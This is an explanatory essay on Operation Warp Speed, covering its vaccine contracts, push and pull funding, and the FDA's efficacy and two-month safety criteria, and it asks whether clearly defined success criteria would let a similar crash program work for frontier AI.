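# Clear success criteria in crash programs, and their absence in frontier AI

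## What was Operation Warp Speed, and what is claimed about its goals?

Operation Warp Speed was a United States government program of 2020 and early 2021 that aimed to deliver COVID-19 vaccines far sooner than normal practice allows. It was a crash program, in which the government spent heavily and did many things at the same time that it would normally do one after another. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, put the usual time for developing a vaccine at ten years or more. Two of the vaccines the program backed finished their clinical trials in ten months, and Americans began receiving shots in December 2020. People have since called for similar programs for Alzheimer's disease, carbon removal and artificial intelligence.

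Whether such requests make sense depends on why the program worked. One explanation is that everybody involved knew in advance what a successful vaccine was, so the government could pay private firms for the result and leave the design to them. *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), an essay from the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, states this explanation clearly. If this explanation is right, the same kind of program would be hard to run for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the firms that develop them, because it is far from clear that anybody has agreed on what success would be.

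### The program

The federal government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) managed the program jointly with the Department of Defense. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, led the science, and General Gustave Perna of the US Army ran operations.

Operation Warp Speed aimed to deliver 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, but the stated deadline changed. In June 2020, HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020) gave the goal as delivering 300 million doses by January 2021. A later edition, which runs to December, said only that the "initial doses" had to be available by January and gave no date for the full 300 million. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by January 31, 2021, which is a clear miss under the June wording and a partial success under the later one. The Government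 Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, used the later wording in its review, *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), and still reported that the program had not yet met its production goal.

The usual figure for the budget is $18 billion. D'Souza and colleagues add that some officials put the true spending at $26–30 billion, while GAO counted about $13 billion in commitments by the end of 2020. The pandemic was forecast to cost the United States about $26 billion a day, so even at the highest spending figure, the program would have paid for itself by ending the pandemic a day or two sooner. This is why the government could afford to pay for vaccines that might fail, and for factories to make them.

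More than 100 vaccine candidates were in development in the spring of 2020. Program officials picked 14, planned to narrow these to about seven, and ended up backing six. The six used three "platforms", or general techniques for showing the immune system a piece of the virus. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines deliver genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make the virus's spike protein. Viral-vector vaccines carry similar instructions inside a harmless virus. Protein vaccines contain the spike protein itself. No vaccine licensed in the United States had used the mRNA or viral-vector platform. The table combines GAO's list of candidates with the awards HHS had announced. Phase 3 is the last and largest stage of clinical trials before a company applies to sell a product.

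| Company | Platform | Announced federal support, to mid-December 2020 | Status at the end of January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | Up to $1.95 billion | Emergency authorization, December 11 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $4.1 billion in all | Emergency authorization, December 18 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | $456 million, then about $1 billion | In phase 3 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion | In phase 3 |
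| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | In phase 3 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | About $2 billion | Not yet in phase 3 |

Operation Warp Speed deliberately spread its vaccine candidates across platforms, because if one vaccine on a platform fails, the others on it become more likely to fail too. D'Souza and colleagues illustrate this with a published model of 20 candidates. Three of the four candidates with the best individual odds share a platform, and choosing those four gives a 63.1% chance that at least one works. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA candidate that has worse individual odds raises the chance to 65.8%. A buyer can choose this way only if it does not care which vaccine succeeds.

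All six vaccine candidates stayed in private hands. The government bought doses and manufacturing capacity, but it was also closely involved in developing and producing the vaccines. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had developed the Moderna vaccine jointly with the company. NIH also oversaw the trial protocols, which drug companies usually decide for themselves. The program posted officers in manufacturing plants and used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government prioritize certain orders, to get suppliers to serve vaccine makers first.

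Program officials chose the candidates, and HHS and the Defense Department signed the contracts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical product may go on sale in the United States, judged the resulting products. There is some dispute over how separate the FDA was from the program. HHS listed it among the program's partner agencies in June 2020 but left it out of the later edition of the list. FDAnews, a trade publication, reported that Stephen Hahn, then the FDA's commissioner, told a House committee that the agency "drew a bright line" between the program and the companies seeking FDA approval. The same committee asked him about reports that Peter Marks, the FDA's top vaccine official, had left the program over worries about political pressure. Before it ruled on the products, the FDA worked with the program and the companies to align what their trials would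 measure, and it gave the companies feedback as they went along.

### Push and pull funding

Economists divide funding for innovation into push funding, which covers a firm's costs as it works, whether or not it succeeds, and pull funding, which pays only for results. An advance purchase agreement is a contract to buy a product before anyone has shown that it works. It counts as pull funding when payment depends on the product's success.

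Operation Warp Speed used both push and pull funding. Only Pfizer turned down push money at the start, and it was to deliver its doses only if the FDA authorized or licensed the vaccine. An example from D'Souza and colleagues shows the reason for mixing the two. Suppose that developing a vaccine costs a firm $1 billion, and that one firm has a 50% chance of success and another a 10% chance. With pull funding alone, the second firm will take part only for a prize of $10 billion. If every successful firm gets that prize, the government should expect to pay $6 billion, while paying both firms' costs directly would come to $2 billion. Push funding is the cheaper way to keep firms with a low chance of success involved, but it gives a firm less reason to finish and rewards firms that exaggerate their costs or their prospects.

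Accounts differ on how much of the money depended on success. According to D'Souza and colleagues, all six companies had contracts that promised a payment per dose once the FDA authorized the vaccine. But according to the Institute for Progress, in every case except Pfizer's, the government committed to buy the doses even if the FDA never authorized them. The official descriptions of the Novavax and Sanofi/GSK awards fit the Institute's account better, since under them the government would own any doses its money produced.

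### Four meanings of "success criteria"

Success criteria are conditions stated in advance for judging whether a program or product has succeeded. In discussions of Operation Warp Speed, the phrase can refer to at least four things, each written by different people.

The administration's goal for Operation Warp Speed was 300 million vaccine doses, with the first by January 2021. This goal measured the combined performance of the government and its suppliers, and included almost no requirements for what a vaccine had to do.

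According to D'Souza and colleagues, the program worked with the FDA and industry on a range of target product profiles, which are written lists of the properties a product must have. The program chose to ask only for protection against the original strain of the virus. It could have asked for a vaccine that would also work against future variants, but that might well have delayed the first doses.

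The acceptance test is the agreed measurement that decides whether a delivered product passes. For the vaccines, this was the phase 3 trial. FDA official Hahn (2020) told a Senate committee that September, in testimony titled *COVID-19*, that a company would apply to the FDA if its trial met "pre specified success criteria". The company set these criteria itself, but Hahn said they should be consistent with recommendations that the FDA had published on June 30.

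The last criterion was safety, the level of risk above which the FDA would refuse a vaccine however well it prevented disease. To issue an emergency use authorization, which permits the distribution of an unlicensed product during a declared emergency, the FDA had to find that a vaccine's known and potential benefits outweighed its known and potential risks. Hahn also expected companies to have a plan for monitoring people after vaccination. This mattered because some vaccines that had passed every test proved to have very rare side effects, especially in younger patients, and their use declined.

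A program can meet some of these conditions and fail others. At the end of January 2021, two vaccines had passed the acceptance test and cleared the safety bar, but the program was well short of its 300 million doses. The conditions for entering the program were different, since they were used to select candidates and could not show whether those candidates had succeeded. GAO lists three, taken from Slaoui and Hepburn's *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020): a candidate needed strong early data, a good prospect of starting phase 3 between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could reliably yield more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

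### The argument from clear goals

The Institute for Progress describes the program's target as "measurable and verifiable". In its wording, the target was at least one safe and effective vaccine that companies could make at scale and that would reach the whole country by the end of 2020. This differs from both official wordings of the goal and is easier to meet than either. The Institute says the target made partnerships with private firms "radically simpler". The companies concentrated on the vaccine and the government on logistics.

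The essay calls Operation Warp Speed an "unhelpful comparison" for projects whose deliverable is underspecified, would require a major scientific advance, or could take many different forms. It says the model would not have hastened smartphones or electric vehicles, since nobody knew beforehand what buyers would want. Carbon capture is a better fit because somebody can check how much carbon has come out of the air.

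Others have reached much the same view. In *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Robertson and Wu (2023) say that most stakeholders must agree on an urgent and specific goal, and that the fundamental research must already exist. Curing cancer does not qualify, in their view, because it is too many problems at once. D’Souza and colleagues make a well-defined technological goal one of five conditions for such a program. They argue that pull funding may be infeasible without a detailed product profile, which is hard to write while much of the basic science is missing. These three findings are not independent, however. Two of the four co-authors on the D’Souza paper work at the Institute for Progress, and Robertson and Wu's memo grew out of a conference that the institute co-hosted.

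The institute's essay does not discuss AI. Applied to frontier AI, its reasoning becomes an argument of roughly this form:

1. Before any COVID-19 vaccine had proved itself, the government and the companies knew what test a vaccine would have to pass.
2. Having that test let the government buy vaccines from private firms without designing them, and this was an important reason for the program's speed.
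3. In general, a government can pay for a result and leave the design to others only if the result is verifiable, which means that a third party such as a court or an auditor can check that it has arrived.
4. Frontier AI has no such test. There is no agreed target, no level of capability at which the work would be finished, and no safety standard that a model passes or fails.
5. So the Warp Speed model does not transfer to frontier AI, or it transfers only if the government first chooses the target, and with it some part of what gets built.

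Premises 1 and 2 are historical and can be checked against the program's record. Premise 2 goes further than the institute does. The essay credits a clear goal with making partnerships simpler, and it lists market-shaping contracts, coordination across government and faster regulation as other features of the model. Premise 3 is about contracts in general and would apply equally to bridges or software. Premise 4 is about AI today and could stop being true. The conclusion needs only premises 3 and 4. The history is evidence for premise 3, so showing that clear criteria did little for vaccines would weaken the argument but not refute it.

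Someone could also easily equivocate by meaning the acceptance test in premise 1 and the program's goal in premise 4. The argument works only if AI lacks the same thing that vaccines had. An AI product for a narrow purpose could have a good acceptance test even if nobody could say what a national AI program was for.

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, grants in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that the industry's definitions of "powerful AI" are vague, and thinks the government should therefore supply "clear definitions, objectives, benchmarks and tests". He proposes as a target an automated AI researcher that would compress ten years of progress into one, and he was certain that a coordinated effort could reach it within a year. Critics of a state program may object that by picking this target, the government would decide what the industry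 should build. The government also picked the target in 2020, but it left open whether the winning vaccine would use mRNA, a viral vector or a protein. The strength of the objection depends largely on whether a target for AI could leave as much open.

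## How did the FDA decide what counted as a successful vaccine?

The FDA set out its criteria for COVID-19 vaccines in two guidance documents. In the first, published on June 30, 2020, it stated how well a vaccine had to work. Pfizer started enrolling people in its phase 3 trial four weeks later. In the second, published on October 6, the FDA stated how long companies should follow their volunteers before asking for emergency authorization. It published both documents before any of the program's companies had phase 3 results, though some of the trials had already begun when it published the second.

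The law required much less. To issue an emergency use authorization, the FDA has to weigh benefits against risks and find it reasonable to believe that a product "may be effective" and that no adequate approved alternative is available. The FDA's October document, *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), explained that a vaccine meant for millions of healthy people needed stronger evidence. The agency wanted at least one well-designed phase 3 trial that showed safety and efficacy "in a clear and compelling manner". It therefore chose the numbers that follow itself, offered them as recommendations, and reserved the right to judge each vaccine case by case.

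### The June guidance

The full text of the June guidance appears in the FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers. The FDA wanted companies to assign volunteers at random to a vaccine or a placebo, keep both volunteers and staff from knowing who got which, and count how many in each group fell ill. Measuring antibodies would have been quicker, but nobody yet knew what level protected people.

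The guidance set three main thresholds. The trial's estimate of vaccine efficacy had to be at least 50%, and the lower end of its confidence interval had to be above 30%. The safety data should cover at least 3,000 people who had received the vaccine at the intended dose, as the FDA typically expects for any vaccine against an infectious disease.

The FDA also suggested counting someone as a case if they had a positive laboratory test and at least one of eleven symptoms, including fever, cough, headache and a runny nose. A vaccine could therefore pass by preventing mostly mild illness.

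### How the efficacy rule works

Vaccine efficacy compares the rate of disease in the two groups:

efficacy = 1 − (rate among the vaccinated ÷ rate among those given placebo)

If the groups are the same size and the company follows them for the same time, it can calculate efficacy from the number of cases instead of the rate. For example, if 50 vaccinated people and 100 people on placebo get COVID-19, efficacy is 1 − 50/100, or 50%.

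The FDA added the second condition because some of that difference could be luck. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the trial were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. In the example, one third of the 150 cases are in the vaccinated group. The standard error of that share is √(⅓ × ⅔ ÷ 150), or 3.85 percentage points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about 7.5 points. At the unfavorable end, 40.9% of cases are among the vaccinated and 59.1% among those on placebo. Efficacy is then 1 − 40.9/59.1, or about 31%, so the vaccine passes.

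It only just passes, and other standard methods put the lower bound at 29% or 30%. *COVID-19 vaccine trials should seek worthwhile efficacy* (Krause, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) uses the same case counts as an example of a result that would barely meet the standard.

Now suppose the trial is smaller, with 20 cases among the vaccinated and 40 on placebo. Efficacy is still 50%, but the interval is wider. By the same calculation, the lower bound is about 17%, so the vaccine fails.

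The 30% condition therefore required a trial to collect enough cases, and a very effective vaccine needed fewer of them. Krause and colleagues describe how this would work in a trial that the World Health Organization (WHO) was planning, which used the same two thresholds. The organizers would declare success early if there were at most 10 cases among the vaccinated when the placebo group reached 40. If not, they would check again at 70 placebo cases, with a limit of 30 among the vaccinated, and at 100, with a limit of 50. The FDA also applied its 30% condition to early analyses, and expected companies to adjust their confidence intervals for repeated analyses.

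Pfizer's and Moderna's results were far from these limits. The Pfizer counts below come from the review article *Comprehensive Highlights of the Universal Efforts towards the Development of COVID-19 Vaccine*, and the Moderna figures come from a summary of its trial, *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine*.

| Trial | Cases, vaccinated | Cases, placebo | Efficacy | Lower bound | Result |
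|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with 150 cases | 50 | 100 | 50% | About 31% | Barely passes |
| Example with 60 cases | 20 | 40 | 50% | About 17% | Fails |
| Pfizer/BioNTech | 8 | 162 | 95% | Well above 30% | Passes |
| Moderna | 11 | 185 | 94.1% | 89.3% | Passes |

Pfizer's trial had 162 cases in the placebo group, so its vaccine would still have met the FDA's threshold with ten times as many cases in the vaccinated group. The first two vaccines authorized would also have met a threshold of 80% efficacy, so the exact threshold did not affect either authorization.

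Pfizer's trial had a Bayesian design, which gives a probability for the efficacy itself instead of a confidence interval, though people have often mislabeled its results as confidence intervals (Ji and Yuan, 2026, *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis*). The company reported a probability of more than 99.99% that true efficacy was above 30%, according to Physician's Weekly. This statistical test differed from the one in the guidance but used the same 30% floor.

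The threshold mattered more for CureVac, a German company outside Operation Warp Speed with its own mRNA vaccine. In mid-2021 CureVac reported 48% efficacy against COVID-19 of any severity. The lower bound of the confidence interval was about 31%, so the vaccine would have met the FDA's second condition and narrowly failed the first. CureVac blamed the new variants circulating where it ran the trial, while outside scientists also suspected the vaccine's low dose and unmodified RNA. The company withdrew its European application that October. By then it was competing with vaccines that had done far better in their own trials, so 52% efficacy might not have helped it much commercially.

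### Why have a floor, and why 50%?

In *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*, the FDA's Doran Fink (2020) gave three reasons why a vaccine that prevents a fifth of cases might not be better than nothing. People might feel safe and stop taking other precautions. The vaccine might interfere with testing better ones. And it might lead to even weaker vaccines through a gradual decline in standards known as "bio-creep".

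The second problem is that giving volunteers a placebo may be unethical once a vaccine is available. Developers then have to compare their vaccine with the existing one, which takes a larger trial because the difference between two vaccines is smaller than the difference between a vaccine and a placebo.

The June guidance allowed a new vaccine to pass a comparison with a proven one if the trial ruled out a disease rate more than 10% higher. In the worst case of bio-creep, each vaccine in a series has a disease rate 10% higher than the last and still passes. If the first has an efficacy of 50%, the next three have about 45%, 40% and 33%. If the first has an efficacy of 20%, the next two have about 12% and 3%, and the one after that is worse than no vaccine. A trial would usually reject a vaccine right at the limit, but a higher starting efficacy still leaves more room for decline.

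Fink added that the risk grows with the number of vaccines in phase 3. If companies test enough weak candidates, one of them will probably look good by chance. Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccines, and companies elsewhere had many more.

None of these arguments leads to 50% in particular. In *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*, Michael Mezher (2020) of the trade publication Regulatory Focus quotes the FDA's Peter Marks as saying, "Can we show you some calculation of how we got there? No." Marks thought that if the FDA went much lower, the bottom of the confidence interval would approach no benefit. If it insisted on 70% or 80%, there might be no vaccine until enough people had caught the virus to produce herd immunity. Since the WHO recommended the same thresholds, a company could aim at much the same target in several countries.

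Some critics worried that the FDA would let through a vaccine that was too weak. The BMJ article *The rush to create a covid-19 vaccine may do more harm than good* warned that widespread use of a first vaccine with only 30% efficacy would "cripple" the development of better ones. Marks himself thought that eradicating the virus would probably require a vaccine with about 70% efficacy and at least 70% of people willing to take it.

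There is also a case for a lower bar. In *Why even a low efficacy COVID-19 vaccine could still be extremely useful*, an article for the vaccine alliance Gavi, Geddes (2021) argues that a vaccine with relatively low efficacy can still prevent significant death and disease. This is hard to dispute if no better vaccine is available and people do not change their behavior. Thousands of people were dying each week in December 2020, so a vaccine with 40% efficacy could have saved many lives before a better one arrived.

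The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether authorizing a weak vaccine would make people careless or delay later vaccines. The trials could not settle either question, and the FDA never had to find out because the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines had strong results.

### The October guidance and the two-month rule

The October guidance kept the efficacy rule and added safety conditions. The best known was that companies should have followed their phase 3 volunteers for a median of at least two months after the last dose, meaning that at least half had been followed for that long. The FDA also wanted a high proportion of volunteers, including well over 3,000 vaccinated people, to be followed for serious side effects for at least one month.

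The FDA chose two months mainly because of past experience with vaccines. Krause and Gruber (2020), who both worked in the FDA's vaccine office, wrote in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks. Two months would leave a little time for doctors to notice and investigate them. *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (Mezher, 2020) reports Marks's examples of such side effects: Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves; transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord; and vasculitis, an inflammation of blood vessels.

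A second reason was efficacy. Some of the antibodies a vaccine produces peak within two to four weeks and then decline. If a company measured efficacy only in those weeks, it might get authorization for a vaccine whose protection was about to disappear. Two months was too short to tell how long protection would last, but it might reveal the start of a rapid decline.

The FDA also worried that a vaccine might make the disease worse. This had happened in the 1960s with a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, and researchers had seen signs of it in animals given experimental vaccines against other coronaviruses. Officials therefore wanted to compare the number of severe cases in the vaccine and placebo groups, and said that five or more in the placebo group would generally be enough.

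Two months of follow-up was a compromise. For a full license, the FDA generally wants at least six months of safety follow-up, and the makers of one shingles vaccine had followed volunteers for a median of more than three years. The WHO had proposed three months of efficacy data for its own emergency listing. Krause and Gruber conceded that there were arguments for waiting longer, especially for vaccines on new platforms, but judged two months to be enough given the pandemic, past experience and the high efficacy the FDA was asking for. Marks said that even a median of seven weeks would be fine (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*).

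### The White House's objections

President Trump had repeatedly called for a vaccine before the election on November 3, and requiring a median follow-up of two months made that very unlikely. The fullest account of the dispute comes from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which Democrats controlled. Hahn, the FDA commissioner, told its investigators that the agency had settled on the two-month requirement during the summer and had informally told the companies about it while they were designing their trials. In September, the FDA sent the written guidance to HHS and the White House for approval. Officials there, including the president's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, objected to the requirement and asked for changes. Hahn refused, partly because he expected that any changes would become public and reduce confidence in the vaccines.

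On September 23, Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said that the White House might not approve it. FDA officials got around him by putting the same advice in the briefing paper for an upcoming meeting of their outside advisers. They published the paper on October 6 without asking for permission. Meadows called Hahn afterwards to say that the White House had approved the guidance. On Twitter, Trump called it "another political hit job".

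Two unnamed administration officials denied that anybody had blocked the guidance and said it had simply gone through review, according to GBH's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). The subcommittee had partisan reasons to think otherwise, but it based its account on Hahn's testimony and on messages that officials sent at the time. Its account also fits what Trump said in public, so it seems unlikely that this was an ordinary review.

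There was still a serious argument for moving faster, because if a vaccine worked, more people would die with every week of waiting. Hahn said that Trump gave saving lives as his reason for wanting quick approval. But the rule may have delayed Pfizer's application by only about eleven days. Pfizer announced its first efficacy results on November 9 and applied for authorization on November 20, once it had the two months of data. Moving faster also risked making the public more reluctant to be vaccinated. Marks said in July that a third to a half of Americans were hesitant about taking a COVID-19 vaccine, and an authorization that appeared to follow the election calendar could have increased that hesitancy.

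The companies knew the criteria in advance because the FDA had told them privately, but the public did not officially learn them until October. The president was still contesting the rule after the companies had built their trials around it. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who by then sat on Pfizer's board, said he could not imagine a company challenging the agency, because drugmakers wanted the public to trust the FDA's part in the process.

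### What the safety test could miss

If a vaccine causes a serious side effect in a proportion *p* of people, the chance that a trial with 3,000 vaccinated people includes no such case is (1 − *p*)^3000. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. So if none of the 3,000 people has the side effect, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3/*n* for any large number of people *n*. The rule applies to any test that works by sampling, including safety tests of AI models.

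A risk of 1 in 1,000 would be very high for a vaccine that 200 million healthy people might take, since it could mean 200,000 serious injuries. The phase 3 trials were much larger than the minimum and could rule out smaller risks. In the Janssen trial, about 22,000 people received the vaccine, enough to rule out a risk above about 1 in 7,300.

The FDA authorized the Janssen vaccine in February 2021. On April 13, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing its use after six women, out of nearly seven million people vaccinated, developed dangerous blood clots with low platelet levels. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later, but in May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different one. By then it had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal, or a little over three per million doses. At that rate, a trial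 would have needed nearly a million vaccinated people to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Janssen's trial did include one, in a young man, but investigators could not tell from a single case whether the vaccine was responsible.

The two-month rule addressed side effects that are slow to appear. The clots usually appeared within two weeks of the injection, so longer follow-up would not have helped. They were hard to detect because they were very rare. In June, the FDA had warned that trials might be too small to detect infrequent reactions, which is one reason it wanted companies to keep monitoring people after vaccination. Doctors found the clots through this kind of monitoring.

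### What the FDA left open

Companies could choose their primary endpoint, the outcome that would decide whether the trial had succeeded. Fink listed the options as COVID-19 of any severity, a more severe form of the disease, or infection with the virus, with or without symptoms. The FDA recommended that every company at least report results using the agency's standard definition of a case, so that people could compare vaccines. Companies also decided when to start counting cases. Pfizer started seven days after the second dose and Moderna started after fourteen.

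The companies chose to test whether their vaccines prevented symptomatic disease of any severity. In the BMJ article *Will covid-19 vaccines save lives?*, Peter Doshi objected that the trials were not designed to answer that question. He expected the public to assume that an "effective" vaccine prevented serious illness, although a vaccine could succeed in a trial by preventing coughs and headaches. Philip Krause of the FDA replied that a trial focused on severe disease might have to be "almost 10 times as big", according to the National Center for Health Research's *Will Covid-19 vaccines save lives?*. The trials, which had 30,000 or 40,000 participants, would then have needed several hundred thousand, or much more time.

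The FDA deliberately accepted a weakness in its criteria by using the prevention of mild disease as a proxy for preventing deaths, which was the government's main goal. The proxy was reasonable because a vaccine that stops people from getting ill at all also stops them from getting severely ill. But a vaccine could still work well against mild cases and badly against severe ones, or the reverse, so the FDA asked companies to track severe disease separately.

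The FDA did not require companies to show that a vaccine reduced transmission. It asked them to measure infections, including those without symptoms, but a company could treat this as a secondary or exploratory question. A vaccine could therefore pass even if vaccinated people caught the virus without noticing and gave it to others. Researchers needed later studies to determine whether vaccination would protect other people or could end the pandemic by itself.

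The FDA also set no minimum for how long protection had to last, so a vaccine that worked well for three months and then faded could have met every numerical criterion in both documents. Testing for a year of protection would have taken at least a year. The FDA did want companies to keep following volunteers for at least one to two years if possible, and it said that authorizing a vaccine was not in itself a reason to end the placebo comparison early.

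## How much of the program's speed came from having clear criteria?

Much of the fast work came before the criteria. The virus's genetic sequence became public on January 10, 2020, and the first vaccine trials in people had begun by the end of March. In March and April, HHS agreed to fund development at Janssen, Moderna and Sanofi. Operation Warp Speed followed in May, and the FDA published its efficacy thresholds on June 30. That was about halfway between the release of the sequence and the first authorization on December 11, so the published thresholds could have sped up only the second half of the work.

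Before June 2020, companies could already have guessed much of what the FDA would want, because the agency had for decades judged vaccines by large placebo-controlled trials. So only some of the clarity was new that year.

### How could criteria have saved time?

The most direct benefit was that a company could design its phase 3 trial once. A company that knows what efficacy it must show, and with what certainty, can work out how many COVID-19 cases the trial needs and how many volunteers to recruit. If the FDA had left the endpoint open until the results were in, a company might have measured the wrong thing and had to start again.

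Known criteria also make it less risky to build a factory early. A company that builds before it has results does not know whether its vaccine works, or whether the regulator will accept it if it does. Suppose the company thinks its vaccine has a 20% chance of working, and that the FDA has a 25% chance of rejecting even a working vaccine. Its chance of a sale is then 15%, so it needs a payoff of about $6.7 billion to justify spending $1 billion. If it is sure that the FDA would accept a working vaccine, $5 billion is enough. But this matters only if the company is spending its own money, because it will build either way if the government is covering the costs.

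Common endpoints also made the candidates easier to compare, and a single board of 11 outside experts monitored all the government-funded trials. By March 2021, the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) could list preliminary efficacy figures for five of the vaccines in one column: 95%, 94.5%, 70%, 72% and 95.6%. The comparison is rough because the trials ran at different times and in different countries, and it probably didn't make anything faster. Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines each had to outperform a placebo, not the other vaccine, and the FDA authorized them within a week of each other.

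The fourth possible benefit is that the government could back several designs at once and wait for the trials to show which ones worked. Trying them in turn would take much longer. If each vaccine took a year to develop, the fourth would arrive after four years. But program officials still made large technical choices before there were any phase 3 results. They had planned to include a fourth platform, which used a weakened virus that can still replicate, but backed no vaccine of that kind. The trials decided only among the six candidates that were left, out of the hundred or more that companies were developing.

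### What did the government pay for?

For five of the six companies, payment mostly did not depend on passing the FDA's test. One would expect it to if the test had allowed the government to buy vaccines without getting involved in how companies made them. In April 2021, GAO published a review of the contracts, including each company's first production contract, which was for 100 million doses.

| Company | Value and date (2020) | Condition for payment | If the government ended the contract |
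|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | $1.95 billion, July | FDA authorization or license, then delivery | No-cost settlement |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion, August | Milestones, plus $3 a dose for authorization by January 31, 2021 | Standard federal terms; failure to get authorization was one ground |
| Janssen | $1 billion, August | Milestones | Full price for finished doses, part of the price for unfinished ones |
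| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion, October | Milestones | Payment for the share of work done, plus reasonable closing costs |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion, July | Milestones | Negotiated payment for work done |
| Sanofi/GSK | $1.8 billion, July | Milestones | Negotiated payment for work done |

These terms largely settle the disagreement between D'Souza and colleagues and the Institute for Progress. The description of a payment per dose, due only on authorization, fits Pfizer's contract and Moderna's bonus but not the rest. The Institute for Progress is right that the other five companies could collect money without an authorization. But it overstates the government's commitment to buy their doses regardless, because the government could end the contracts and pay only for work already done.

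The six contracts were worth about $8.75 billion, and Moderna's bonus could add $300 million. Only about a quarter of this money depended on authorization.

For the other companies, the FDA's test determined whether anybody could use the vaccine. HHS said the government would distribute the Sanofi/GSK doses to the public only if the FDA authorized them. In early 2022, the government still had contracts for 500 million doses from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi/GSK, but the FDA had not authorized any of their vaccines, and the Congressional Research Service described the planned use of these doses as "unspecified".

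The test had much more influence on repeat orders. After the Pfizer and Moderna trials succeeded, the government ordered another 200 million doses from each company between December 2020 and February 2021. Pfizer's orders added about $4 billion, and Moderna's added about $3.3 billion at the $16.50 a dose set in its August contract. Together they make up 40% of the $18.2 billion in vaccine contracts that the Congressional Research Service listed in March 2021. That total appears to be the source of the usual figure for the program's budget. If Pfizer's first order and Moderna's bonus are included, about half of the $18.2 billion went on doses that the government would probably not have paid for if the trials had failed.

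Moderna knew about this prize from the start. Its August contract gave the government the option to buy 400 million more doses, worth $6.6 billion, so Moderna had a strong reason to pass the test even though the government was covering its costs. AstraZeneca was an exception because it received an order for 200 million more doses in October, before it had any phase 3 results.

Pfizer's contract is the best example of a government paying for a result and leaving the rest to the company. In BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed's successes, limitations and lessons* (2021), Moncef Slaoui, the program's scientific leader, said that 90% of what the program did for Pfizer was to create a financial incentive to take the risk. Pfizer and BioNTech made all the technical decisions. The government gave up two powers it had with the other five companies. It could not post officials in Pfizer's plants, and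 it had no right to have another manufacturer make the vaccine if Pfizer stopped.

Pfizer, which was to be paid only for success, got its authorization just a week before Moderna, which had a similar vaccine and federal money from April onward. Pfizer was large enough to pay for its own trials, while Moderna was small and might not have been able to raise enough money in time. The two cases suggest that both ways of paying can work quickly if the vaccine is good.

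This weakens the second premise of the argument from clear goals, that having a test let the government buy vaccines without designing them. The government left the design to the companies, but for five of the six it also paid for the work as it progressed and monitored it closely, so it was not relying on the test alone.

### Was the science already done?

The economist Alex Tabarrok, who argued in 2020 for a much larger program, thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from its success. In Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do*, he points out that the program made no scientific discoveries. The main ideas behind mRNA vaccines came from decades of earlier work, paid for by universities, governments and private investors. He says the government mostly scaled up things people already knew how to do. It promised to buy doses, relaxed the rules on the order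 of trials, paid for large trials, and built factories early.

Clear criteria are not on that list or among Tabarrok's four conditions for repeating the program, which are known science, lighter regulation, social benefits far above private profits, and people who are already motivated. But a promise to buy approved vaccines is meaningless unless somebody can approve them. He seems to take the FDA's test for granted, so its absence from his lists doesn't show that it made no difference.

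The companies' accounts support his point about science. All six told GAO auditors that earlier experience with their platforms had helped with steps developers would normally repeat for each new vaccine. One had more than ten earlier animal toxicology studies to draw on and decided it did not need new ones before proceeding. Janssen had already used its viral vector in an Ebola vaccine.

D'Souza and colleagues express this maturity as a technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 for basic research to 9 for a technology in use. They put mRNA vaccines at "around" 6 or 7 just before the pandemic. On HHS's version of the scale for medical products, a product at level 6 is in its first small trials in people, and a product at level 7 is in phase 2 trials while the company scales up manufacturing.

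The estimate is plausible for the mRNA platform, but it is the economists' own. The GAO review they cite rated the COVID-19 vaccines themselves, and only as of January 2021. By then Pfizer's and Moderna's were at level 8, AstraZeneca's and Janssen's at 7, and the two protein vaccines at 6. No COVID-19 vaccine would have been near level 6 a year earlier, since nobody had tested one in people.

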